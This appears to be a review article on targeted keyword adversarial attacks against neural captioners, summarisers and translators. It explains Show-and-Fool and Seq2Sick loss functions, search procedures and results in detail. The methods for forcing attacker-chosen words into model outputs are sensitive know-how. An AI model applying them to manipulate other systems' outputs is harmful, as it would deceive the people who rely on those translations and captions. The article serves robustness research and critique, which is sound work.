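# Targeted keyword attacks on neural sequence models

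## What a targeted keyword attack is and how it differs from an untargeted one

A targeted keyword attack makes a small change to the input of a text-generating neural network to make words chosen by the attacker appear in the output. The network may be a translator, a summariser, an image captioner or a chatbot. These are all sequence models, which generate output one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time. The attack succeeds only if every chosen keyword appears somewhere in the output, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the output becomes different or worse in any way.

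Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, set out the keyword goal for programs that caption photographs, and Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, applied it to translation and summarisation. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the danger with the English sentence "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order". A correct German translation is "Polizist hilft Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten". If "hilft" (helps) becomes "verhaftet" (arrests), the policeman is arresting the protesters instead of helping them. This example is invented, but translation software has made errors of this kind without any attacker.

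### Two accidental mistranslations

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that showed him beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's software translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report cited in Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). The police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would not comment further. A Facebook engineering manager apologized and said that the company's translation systems "made an error", according to Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*.

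The cause of the error is uncertain. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, notes that the colloquial Arabic for "good morning to you all" differs by one letter from the Arabic for "hurt them". Arab News called the cause unclear because it saw no apparent similarity between the Arabic greeting and the resulting Hebrew or English phrases.

Users in Hong Kong noticed the other error in June 2019, during a week of violent clashes between police and protesters. Google Translate rendered "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" with the Chinese for "happy" in place of "sad". The news agency AFP, in a report carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2019), got the same result when it tried the sentence, but an hour later the translation was correct. Some other combinations of countries or territories also produced the error, which suggests a general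 weakness rather than a rule written for Hong Kong. One student on Twitter said the mistranslation was deliberate. Google told AFP that automatic systems sometimes make unintentional mistakes, such as turning a negative into a positive.

In both cases people typed ordinary sentences that nobody had altered to get a particular output, so neither was an attack. Researchers cite the incidents because they show the harm a single wrong phrase can do. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, point out that some wrong translations are far more serious than others. If the software had turned the greeting into "fish bicycle", that would also have been an error, but a much less harmful one than "attack them". Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, add that the public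 finds such errors only occasionally and by chance, whereas an attacker could search for them systematically.

### How a sequence model generates text

The model first splits its input into tokens and looks up an embedding for each, a vector of numbers that represents the token. In the basic design that Cheng and colleagues describe, an encoder network reads these vectors in order, updates an internal state at each one, and passes the final state to a decoder network. At each position in the output, the decoder uses the encoder's state and the token it has just generated to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. An image captioner works the same way, with an image-recognition network as the encoder. Most chatbots have no separate encoder. Instead, a single chain of layers processes all the text so far and converts the vector at the last position into logits, as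 *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) explains.

A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The decoding method is the rule for choosing a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each position. It is fast, but it can miss a good sentence whose first word is not the most probable, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives as its main drawback. Beam search keeps several partial outputs and ranks them by the sum of their tokens' log probabilities.

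Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "a" a probability of 0.4, and the most likely second word has a probability of 0.3 after "the" and 0.9 after "a". Greedy decoding picks "the" and produces a two-word text with probability 0.18. Beam search with a width of two also keeps "a" and finds a text with probability 0.36.

Under greedy decoding, a keyword appears at a position exactly when its logit there is the largest. Under beam search, a keyword with the largest logit can still be dropped because another partial text scores higher than the one containing it. Under both methods, the model uses each generated token to compute the next, so an attacker who forces a keyword into the third position may change every token from the fourth position on.

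### Adversarial examples, access and BLEU

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a model produce a wrong output. The idea comes from classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For classifiers, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a targeted attack as one that produces a class the attacker selected, and an untargeted attack as one that produces any incorrect class. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible edit to text changes a character or a word, which a reader can usually spot.

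Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output scores. In a black-box attack, they don't have the weights or gradients, but they can often submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box experiments test a model against a worst case, and most early work on keyword attacks used them.

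Nearly all of these papers compare texts using BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in two texts overlap and penalises short texts. A higher score means the texts are more alike. Some authors report it from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100. BLEU counts only exact matches, so a synonym or a different form of the same word does not count, as Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) caution in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*.

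### Attack goals in order of demand

A classifier may have ten classes or a thousand, but a translation model can output any sequence of words from its vocabulary. The translation models of Ebrahimi and colleagues had output vocabularies of 49,000 to 69,000 words. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{47}$ different texts of exactly ten tokens. The table gives the fraction of these texts that would satisfy each goal.

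| Goal | What counts as success | Acceptable ten-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | The output differs from the original output | All but one |
| Non-overlapping | The output differs at every position | 99.98% |
| Muting | One given word is gone | 99.98%, or 49,999 texts if the rest must stay as it was |
| Keyword anywhere | Every chosen keyword appears | 1 in 5,000 for one keyword, 1 in 28 million for two |
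| Word replacement | One given word has become another given word | 1 in 50,000 at a fixed position, or one text if the rest must stay as it was |
| Whole chosen output | The output matches a chosen text | One text |

The counts show how many texts would satisfy each goal, but the shares are not an attacker's chances of success. Most of the $10^{47}$ texts are gibberish that no working model would generate, and an attacker does not draw from them at random.

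Cheng and colleagues did not test untargeted attacks because changing a single "the" or "a" in the output would count as success. Others define the untargeted goal as a fall in translation quality, which is a little stricter, but random changes can do almost as much damage as a white-box attack. When Ebrahimi and colleagues inserted a character into the words of French sentences, the English translations scored a BLEU of 4.74 with gradient-guided insertions and 4.85 with random ones. The same model scored about 37 on clean French, with beam search. Such a similar result reveals little about either method, and Ebrahimi and colleagues recommended judging attackers by specific goals instead.

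A non-overlapping attack has to change the output at every position. Cheng and colleagues describe the new output as sharing no words with the original, but their test is weaker because it only compares the words at each position. One of their successful attacks changed the summary "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which shares "a", "the" and "world" with the original but has them in different positions.

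Muting, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a controlled attack, removes one chosen word from the translation, but the attacker doesn't choose what replaces it. They suggest that someone might mute a name to protect privacy, or mute "not" or "kidding" to corrupt the meaning. In one of their German examples, a misspelling of the name Auguste removed "Augustine" from the English translation, which then referred to a woman named Rutgers.

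In a targeted keyword attack, the attacker chooses a word that must appear somewhere in the output. Only a small fraction of possible texts meet this goal, whereas nearly all of them would satisfy an untargeted attack. Each additional keyword cuts that fraction by a factor of thousands. Chen and colleagues call this an intermediate option between disturbing a caption and dictating it, because the keywords can appear in any order and the model can generate any sentence around them. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) judge the keyword attack both more dangerous than an untargeted one and harder to build.

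Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, compared how often an attack changes a model's output with how often it steers the output towards what the attacker chose. They added faint noise to photographs, gave the clean and altered versions to four openly available models that answer questions about images, and compared 6,615 pairs of answers. A text-difference score registered a change in 66.4% of the pairs. Only 0.756% (50 pairs) contained anything related to the attacker's chosen phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. The 66.4% is an average across models that behaved very differently. BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, never changed its answer, while the other three changed theirs at least 99% of the time. A more direct attack might well do better than 0.756%, because this method passed the attack through a second network that, by Liu and Lao's account, partly erases the chosen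 phrase. Even so, a study that counted every changed answer as a success would have reported thousands of successes, almost none of which contained anything related to that phrase.

Word replacement specifies both the word to remove from the output and the word that must take its place. Changing "hilft" to "verhaftet" is an example of replacement, since "verhaftet" anywhere in any sentence would meet the plain keyword goal. Authors differ on how to treat the rest of the text. Wallace and colleagues stop their search as soon as the chosen output token has changed to the chosen mistranslation, even if the rest of the translation has changed too. Ebrahimi and colleagues also require the rest of the translation to stay close to the original, which they check with BLEU.

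In the most extreme case, the attacker dictates the entire output. NIST cites an attack on speech recognition in which a recording that sounds almost unchanged is transcribed as any text the attacker chooses. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a targeted attack on image-reading models as an exact match with a preset text, though its search procedure stops once the output is similar enough. Replacing one word and keeping everything else intact also leaves only one acceptable text, but that text is one word different from what the model would have written without the attack, while a dictated text can differ by any amount. Cheng and colleagues note that some sentences are impossible for a given model to generate.

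So the ranking reflects how strict each goal is, which need not match how hard it is to achieve in practice. Cheng and colleagues call the keyword goal more challenging than the non-overlapping one, yet their attack placed a single keyword more often than it changed every position. Meeting one goal also does not guarantee meeting the other. The "verhaftet" sentence contains the keyword but keeps eight of its nine words in their original positions, so it succeeds as a keyword attack and fails as a non-overlapping one.

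### Few changes to the input, little change to the rest of the output

Making only a small change to the input and keeping the output intact apart from the planted word are two separate requirements. People tend to assume both when they hear of a "small" attack, but the keyword goal by itself includes neither. An attacker could produce the keyword by replacing the whole input with a new sentence about an arrest, or could change a single input word and get the keyword in the middle of nonsense.

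Researchers limit changes to the input separately from the goal of making the keywords appear. Cheng and colleagues penalise the number of changed words, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues penalise the distance in meaning between old and new tokens. Neither penalty limits how much the output changes. Cheng and colleagues give three example summaries with the target keywords "police arrest". In one, changing two input words turned "north korea enters fourth winter of food shortages" into "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages", which keeps most of the original. In another, changing three input words turned a summary about Congolese rebels entering a town into one about Nordic police making arrests in Congo. The input edits are about equally small, and each attack counts as one success.

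BLEU scores are also hard to compare across papers, because papers apply the metric to different pairs of texts. Cheng and colleagues compare the original input with the altered input, so a high score means a light edit and doesn't measure the output. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare the outputs for those two inputs. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report how far the translation's BLEU score falls, and treat a larger fall as better for the attack. An attack that inserted its keyword but ruined the rest of the translation would therefore do well on Sadrizadeh and colleagues' measure and fail Ebrahimi and colleagues' test.

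Michel and colleagues propose scoring separately how much of the input's meaning an attack preserves and how much it degrades the output. For keyword attacks, they would adjust the output score to measure whether the keyword is present, and the input score to measure whether the keyword's translation is absent from the altered source. By that standard, an attacker who puts "arrests" in the English source to get "verhaftet" in the German translation has not exposed a fault in the translator.

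## A loss function that asks for a word at any position, and its tests on image captions

A gradient-based search needs a number that shrinks as the attack gets closer to working. Checking whether a word appears in the output gives only a yes or no, which doesn't show whether the attack is getting closer. In 2017 Chen and colleagues designed a loss function that provides such a number for Show-and-Fool, their attack on image captioners. Their main target was Show-and-Tell, an encoder-decoder captioner that Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Show and Tell*. Newer image-reading models have since replaced captioners of this design, but researchers who attack text models kept the loss function.

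### The margin at one position

Researchers who attacked image classifiers already had most of what Chen and colleagues needed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a family of attacks whose loss compares two logits, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) sets out. For a keyword $K$ at output position $t$, the comparison is

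$$m_t = \max_{k \neq K} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K)}$$

where $z_t^{(k)}$ is the logit of word $k$ at that position. This margin is the best other word's logit minus the keyword's. It is positive while some other word leads and negative once the keyword leads.

The loss also has a floor, $\max\{-\epsilon, m_t\}$. When the keyword leads by $\epsilon$ or more, the term stays at $-\epsilon$ and its gradient is zero, so the search stops trying to increase the lead. With $\epsilon = 0$, it stops at a bare lead, which a tiny further change to the input could undo. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) used $\epsilon = 0$ on classifiers. Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1, except in their tests of transfer to other models.

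Chen and colleagues use logits rather than probabilities because the slope of a softmax probability is $p(1-p)$, which is almost zero for a very unlikely word. The search would then have almost no gradient to follow when the keyword is far behind. The margin's slope with respect to the keyword's logit is $-1$ until the keyword has its full lead. This argument is weaker against a loss based on the log probability, because the slope of $\log p$ is $1-p$, which is close to 1 for an unlikely word. Chen and colleagues also tried that loss, and it worked about as well on an undefended captioner.

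### From a whole caption to a word anywhere

An attacker who dictates a whole caption $S$ knows which word belongs at each position. The loss is then the sum of the floored margins over positions:

$$L_{\text{caption}} = \sum_t \max\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\}$$

If every margin is negative, greedy decoding produces exactly $S$. Chen and colleagues also describe a simpler version that only raises the target words' logits, because they treat the rest of the log probability as constant. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, object that it isn't constant, because softmax's denominator changes with the noise. They are right, but the margin version doesn't rely on this assumption, since the denominator doesn't affect which word has the highest probability.

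With keywords, the attacker has no position in mind. Chen and colleagues compute the floored margin at every position, keep the smallest one for each keyword, and add these up over the $M$ keywords:

$$L_{\text{keyword}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_t \max\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{k \neq K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\}$$

Because the formula takes a minimum over positions, the search promotes each keyword only at the position where it is closest to being the highest-scoring word. The formula has no term for the other words in the caption, so it does not reward keeping the original ones.

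Sadrizadeh and colleagues later gave evidence that the choice of position matters. Their attack on translation models uses a different loss, but at each step it reselects the position where the keyword's logit is closest to the highest logit. When they fixed the position instead, the success rate dropped sharply.

### Keyword collision

The formula has a flaw when there are two or more keywords. Suppose, as an invented example, that a captioner is about to output "a man sits" and the attacker wants the caption to include "dog" and "cat", with $\epsilon = 1$.

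| Position | Leading word | Logit of "dog" | Logit of "cat" | Margin for "dog" | Margin for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a", 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | "man", 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | "sits", 7 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Both keywords have their smallest margin at position 2, so the loss is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. But only one word can go there, a problem Chen and colleagues call keyword collision.

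Suppose the search now changes the image so that the logit of "dog" at position 2 rises to 5.5. "Dog" leads "man" by 0.5, so its margin is −0.5. "Cat" now trails "dog" by 1.1, so its margin is 1.1. The loss has fallen to 0.6, and the search can lower it further by pushing "cat" past "man" into second place. After that, the loss stays at zero, because any change that lowers one keyword's margin raises the other's by the same amount. If "dog" leads "cat" by 0.3, for example, the margins are −0.3 and 0.3. Two keywords leading at separate positions could bring the loss down to −2.

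Chen and colleagues' remedy is a gate. Whenever a different keyword leads at a position, the gate replaces the margin there with a very large constant:

$$g_{t,j}(x) = \begin{cases} A & \text{if another keyword leads at position } t \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, "dog" leads at position 2, so the gate rules out that position for "cat". The smallest margin left for "cat" is 4, at position 3. The term for "dog" stays at −0.5, so the loss is 3.5. The earlier loss of 0.6 for the same image was misleadingly low. Minimizing the new loss pushes the search to raise "cat" at a position where it can appear.

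Cheng and colleagues used the same keyword loss for text, with a mask in place of the gate. As printed, their mask sets a keyword's margin to infinity at every position where any keyword leads, including that keyword itself. In the example, the mask would exclude the position where "dog" now leads. The smallest remaining margin for "dog" is 4, at position 1, so the loss would be 4 + 4 = 8. The printed loss can never go below zero, because a keyword's margin is negative only where that keyword leads, and the mask covers all those positions. The floor at $-\epsilon$ therefore has no effect, and even with a single keyword, the search would start trying to add a second copy.

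This may be only a mistake in the formula. Cheng and colleagues describe finding places for the "remaining keywords", which fits the gate better than the printed mask. But the version they published at the AAAI conference in 2020 has the same formula, so anyone who implements the attack from the paper should check this line. The printed mask would do little harm with one keyword if the search stops at its first success, but with several it could pull the search away from keywords already placed.

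### Which caption to feed the decoder

Each word depends on the ones before it, and the numbers at position 3 in this example were computed for a caption that begins "a man". Once "dog" overtakes "man" at position 2, those numbers no longer apply. After "a dog", the captioner might well score "and" highest at position 3 and only produce "cat" at position 5.

When an attacker dictates the whole caption, the target caption supplies the preceding words that the decoder needs, but a keyword attack has no target sentence. Chen and colleagues start by feeding the decoder the caption that the model wrote for the clean photograph. After every five steps of the search, they run the captioner on the altered image and feed its latest caption back in. Between these updates, the loss is calculated using a caption that the model may no longer write, so a keyword can score highest in the loss calculation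 and still be missing from the output. They count a success only if the keywords appear in the caption that the model generates.

### Show-and-Fool on 1,000 photographs

The full search minimises the loss, multiplied by a weight $c$, plus the squared distance between the original and altered images:

$$\min_\delta \ c \cdot L(I + \delta) + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here $I$ is the photograph and $\delta$ is the noise. A larger $c$ makes the attack more likely to succeed but permits more noise. Chen and colleagues searched for $c$ separately for each image, raising it tenfold at a time until an attack worked and then narrowing it down. They also wrote each pixel as the hyperbolic tangent of a free variable, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, to keep every pixel in the valid range.

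They tested the attack on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs from MSCOCO, a standard captioning dataset. They used the model's caption for another photograph as the target caption, and took target keywords from the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in such a caption. A thousand search steps took about 38 seconds on one graphics card. The table gives the results for the margin loss and the log-probability loss, with the average noise size, $\|\delta\|_2$, in successful attacks.

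| Goal | Success, margin loss | Noise | Success, log-probability loss | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.21 | 95.4% | 1.86 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 | 99.2% | 1.31 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 | 96.9% | 2.02 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 | 95.7% | 2.12 |

The noise was tiny. Even the average noise for three keywords, if spread equally over the roughly 268,000 colour values that the encoder reads, would change each value by less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

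Under both losses, forcing the model to produce two or three keywords took more noise than forcing a whole caption, although far more captions would satisfy the keyword goal. One plausible reason is that the whole-caption attack has a fixed target sentence, whereas in the keyword attack the words fed to the decoder keep changing.

Both kinds of target were also easier than they could have been. Chen and colleagues took target captions from the model's own output to be sure that it could write them. The keywords came from such captions too, so each set of two or three, such as "soccer", "group" and "playing", had already appeared together in a sentence written by the model. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of how the attack would do with three unrelated words, or with a word that the captioner almost never uses.

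The attack did not preserve the original caption. In one example, Chen and colleagues altered a photograph that the model had captioned "A cake that is sitting on a table", aiming for the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee". The new caption was "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". The attack was also fairly weak at keeping all three keywords in the model's other likely captions. Of its next two choices for the same altered image, one had no cat and the other had a toy instead of the frisbee.

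The 4% of three-keyword attacks that failed usually still put some of the keywords in the caption. At the smallest weight, $c = 1$, the failed captions contained 1.07 of the three keywords on average. With the noise penalty weak enough, they contained about 1.5, but the noise in those images was between 13 and 29, at least five times the average for a successful attack.

### Transfer to other captioners

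Chen and colleagues then tested altered images on captioning models that had not been used to create them. They tested only images altered to produce a whole target caption, so the experiment doesn't directly measure whether keyword attacks transfer to other models.

The main test was on Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioning model that processes the image again for each word it generates. Two captioning models rarely describe a photograph in the same words, so Chen and colleagues first measured how closely the models' captions matched on clean photographs. The BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.352. With the strongest attack settings, Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions for the altered images scored 0.245 against the target captions. Chen and colleagues call the two scores close and conclude that most of the shortfall comes from ordinary differences between the models. That seems generous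 for a score 30% lower, but the attack clearly moved the captions towards the targets, since the score was only 0.109 with the weakest settings.

These images needed far more noise, about 22 on average, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary whole-caption attack. The margin loss's adjustable floor also helped. With $\epsilon = 5$ and noise of about 11, the margin loss scored 0.240, nearly as good as the strongest setting. The log-probability loss, which has no such floor, scored 0.207 with the same amount of noise. Apparently, when the target words win by more on one model, they can lose some of that lead on another and still win.

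Individual captions suggest what a test of keyword transfer might have found. Chen and colleagues altered a snowboarding photograph until Show-and-Tell wrote "A black cat laying on top of a suitcase". Given the same image, Show-Attend-and-Tell described a black and white cat on a bed with "a bag of luggage". The word "cat" transferred but "suitcase" didn't, although "luggage" has roughly the same meaning. Both models used the same encoder design and were trained on MSCOCO, so an attacker with a less similar surrogate should expect worse transfer.

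### Words at fixed positions

Xu and colleagues studied attacks that aim for what they call a partial caption, in which the attacker fixes the words at some positions and leaves the others free. For example, the attacker might require "dog" as the second word and "frisbee" as the seventh. This goal is stricter than Show-and-Fool's keyword goal but looser than requiring a whole caption.

The probability of a partial caption is hard to compute because each fixed word's probability depends on the free words before it. The calculation has to sum over every way to fill the gaps, and three gaps with a vocabulary of 10,000 words can be filled in $10^{12}$ ways. One of Xu and colleagues' two methods, generalised expectation maximisation, keeps only the three most likely words for each gap, which leaves 27 combinations. It alternates between estimating which words will fill the gaps and adjusting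 the noise to make the fixed words more probable. The other method fills the gaps with the model's best guesses and increases the margin by which the resulting caption outscores the highest-scoring alternative.

The tests used 1,000 MSCOCO photographs, with five target captions for each. The captioners attacked were Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the success rates of the expectation-maximisation method.

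| Captioner | Whole caption | One word free | Three words free | One word fixed | Three words fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | 99.3% | 91.5% | 56.0% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| SCST | 99.2% | 91.7% | 51.8% | 63.4% | 78.4% |
| Show-and-Tell | 44.0% | 50.3% | 34.1% | 46.1% | 49.6% |

Leaving three words free makes the goal less strict, yet it cut the success rate on Show-Attend-and-Tell from 99% to 56%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that each free word adds, which affects every fixed word after it. Part of the drop comes from the choice of method, since the second method reached 75% on the same task. However, the second method did worse than expectation maximisation when only three words were fixed (71% against 89%).

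Show-and-Tell was much harder to control than the other two models, and the attack succeeded less often the later in the caption the word had to appear. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Show-and-Tell's decoder, which receives the image only once, at the start, so the noise can influence a late word only through the words before it. The other two decoders receive the image at every word. The difficulty of placing late words is a good reason for an attacker to let the word appear anywhere, as Show-and-Fool does.

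Differences in setup may explain some of the gap between 44% on Show-and-Tell and Chen and colleagues' 95.8%. Xu and colleagues reran Show-and-Fool on whole captions, with a different trained copy of the model, and got 65.9% with the margin loss and 52.3% with the version that simply raises logits. Their own expectation-maximisation method reached 71.3% on that copy and 44.0% on the first, so the copy alone makes a large difference. They also fixed the weight at 1 for every image, whereas Chen and colleagues started at 1 and searched for a better value. Finally, they left a slack constant in the Show-and-Fool code at its default of 10,000. If that constant is $\epsilon$, the loss never reached its floor, and the search kept pushing up words that already scored highest.

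In another test on Show-Attend-and-Tell, Xu and colleagues varied only the weight of the penalty on noise, and the success rate for whole captions ranged from 1.2% to 99.6%. A success rate is therefore weak evidence of how robust a captioner is unless it is reported with the amount of noise and the effort spent on each image.

Xu and colleagues also tried target captions in styles that the models seldom produced. Only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced a passive sentence, and none of the three produced a relative clause. The test was small, but its results are consistent with Chen and colleagues' caution in choosing targets that the model had already generated.

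### An attack through the encoder alone

Chen and colleagues argued that captioners are inherently harder to attack than classifiers. As evidence, they altered 800 photographs with two standard classifier attacks, which made the encoder assign the chosen label every time. They then passed the images to Show-and-Tell and counted an attack as successful if the caption contained any word from the label or its broader categories, such as "food" for "broccoli". Even so, the two attacks succeeded only 22.4% and 34.5% of the time.

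Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, offered a simpler explanation. The decoder takes its input from an internal layer of the encoder, not from the encoder's label, so an attack on the label may leave that input mostly unchanged. They therefore trained a network to produce noise that makes this layer respond to one photograph as it would to another. The decoder then tends to describe the other photograph, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the decoder.

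On Show-and-Tell, between 31.9% and 64.1% of the altered images got exactly the caption of the target photograph, depending on how much noise was allowed. (The paper's text gives 66.7% as the top figure, but its results table lists that number under Show-Attend-and-Tell.) The attack succeeded much less often than Show-and-Fool, which reached 95.8%, and used about three times as much noise, but it needed much less access to the model. The result also weakens Chen and colleagues' argument by showing that the classifier attacks did badly at least partly because they targeted the wrong layer.

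Aafaq and colleagues also checked their failed attempts for keywords, and found at least one in about 94% of the captions and three in about 90%. These figures aren't comparable with Show-and-Fool's 1.5 out of three. Their keywords were the words that the target caption shared with the encoder's top three labels, and their attack didn't aim at those words in particular, which appeared with the rest of the target photograph's description.

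### Why photographs are easier than sentences

All these attacks depend on being able to change a pixel by any amount. A gradient gives the direction in which each colour value should move, and a very small step in that direction still produces a valid image. The squared-distance penalty is smaller when the change is spread across many values. Moving one value by 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while moving a hundred values by 0.01 each adds only 0.01 in total.

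In text, a small step from one word's embedding usually lands at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Spreading small changes across the whole input is also the wrong aim, because it alters every word slightly, while the attacker wants to replace one or two words and leave the rest alone. When Cheng and colleagues moved from images to text, they could keep the keyword loss but had to replace the penalty and the search.

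## White-box experiments on summaries and translations

The simplest way to adapt an image attack to text is to change the word embeddings freely during the search, then replace each one with the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues tried this on 100 sentences from Gigaword, a collection of news text used to train summarisers, and it never produced the keywords.

The problem arises when the attack swaps the point found by the search for the nearest word. Rounding a photograph's colour values to whole numbers moves each value by at most half a step, but the nearest word can be far from the point. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words leaves almost all of that space empty. The attacker can therefore infer very little about the loss at the word from a low loss at the point.

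Optimisation over discrete tokens is still a central difficulty of attacks on text, according to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025). *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) reports that this difficulty has led researchers to concentrate on edits that preserve a sentence's meaning, such as translating it into another language and back. Those edits can cause a model to make errors, but they give an attacker no obvious way to make it produce a particular word.

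### How Seq2Sick searches

Seq2Sick keeps the keyword loss from the captioning attack, apart from the altered mask, and changes how the search moves. Its full objective is

$$\min_\delta \ L(X+\delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w \in W} \|x_i + \delta_i - w\|_2 \quad \text{with every } x_i + \delta_i \in W$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th input word, $\delta_i$ is the change to it, and $W$ is the set of embeddings of real words.

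The final condition matters most. After every step, the search moves each vector to the nearest real word, an operation called projection. It therefore computes the next gradient from an actual sentence and can correct for any damage from the projection. The naive method projects only once, at the end, after which it can't correct the damage.

The term with $\lambda_1$ is a group lasso, a penalty that favours leaving most words unchanged. Under the captioning attack's squared penalty, moving one embedding by 3 gives a penalty of 9, and so does moving nine embeddings by 1 each, so the penalty does not favour concentrating the changes in a few words. The group lasso adds up the distances without squaring them, so the penalty is 3 for moving one embedding and 9 for moving nine. At each step, the search shortens every change by a fixed amount and cancels any change shorter than that amount. If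 the amount is 0.5, a change of length 2 shrinks to 1.5, while a change of length 0.4 is cancelled, which restores the original word.

The $\lambda_2$ term, which Cheng and colleagues call gradient regularisation, penalises distance from the nearest real word. They added it because the search often moved into regions far from any real word.

Earlier attacks on text models mostly searched greedily for the best single word and position to change at each step, which takes longer as the input grows. Seq2Sick searches all positions at once and needs only one gradient calculation per step. Its slowest part is finding the nearest word for each vector. The printed algorithm adds the gradient to the current change instead of subtracting it, which is presumably a misprint because it would increase the loss.

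### What each part contributes

In the first version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and reran the attack with two keywords. Without projection at every step, success fell to zero or nearly zero. The table shows the results of removing the other two parts, along with the average number of input words changed. DUC2003 and DUC2004 are also sets of news text for testing summarisers.

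| Data | Full method | Without group lasso | Without the near-word term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword summaries | 96.5%, 4.96 words | 91.4%, 16.53 words | 92.8%, 4.96 words |
| DUC2003 summaries | 87.6%, 5.57 words | 95.7%, 15.74 words | 87.9%, 5.57 words |
| DUC2004 summaries | 87.8%, 5.14 words | 95.0%, 15.60 words | 87.0%, 5.14 words |
| Translations | 91.0%, 4.0 words | 100%, 6.4 words | 91.0%, 4.1 words |

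The group lasso reduces the number of words the attack changes, but on three of the four datasets the attack succeeded more often without it, as one might expect when the search can rewrite about half of the input.

The near-word term had very little effect. Cheng and colleagues write that removing it lowers the success rate and makes the edits larger, but their tables show a clear difference only on Gigaword, where the term raised the success rate by 3.7 percentage points. One possible reason is that projection already leaves every vector exactly on a real word, where this penalty is zero. The version they published in 2020 omits these tables, so its readers can't see that the other two techniques account for nearly all of the attack's effect.

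### Results by number of keywords

The summariser and the English-German translator were both LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, and both were tiny by current standards. Cheng and colleagues trained the summariser on 380,000 pairs of texts and the translator on 453,000. They attacked 1,000 Gigaword sentences averaging 30 words, and 500 English sentences from a dataset of image descriptions, averaging 11.5 words.

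The keywords were drawn at random from the output vocabulary, excluding words such as "a" and "the". This made the test harder than the one for Show-and-Fool, where all the keywords came from captions the model had written.

| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Input BLEU | Translations: success | Words changed | Input BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every position different | 86.0% | 2.17 | 0.828 | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |
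| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.04 | 0.801 | 100% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 4.96 | 0.523 | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.86 | 0.413 | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |

The attack could almost always force a single keyword into the output by changing about two input words. Success rates on DUC2003 and DUC2004 follow the same pattern, at 99.6% for one keyword, about 88% for two and about 38% for three.

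Three keywords succeed together 43% of the time on Gigaword, but would do so more than 99% of the time if they didn't interfere with each other. Most of the summaries Cheng and colleagues print are under a dozen words long, so three keywords take up a good part of the text and the model has to fit a sentence around them. The misprinted mask in the keyword loss would also lower the success rate with several keywords, if the code has the same error.

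With three keywords, the edits were no longer small. The attack changed 29% of the words in an average Gigaword sentence and 46% in an average sentence for translation. The abstract's claim of high success with fewer than three changed words is true for one keyword but not for two or three.

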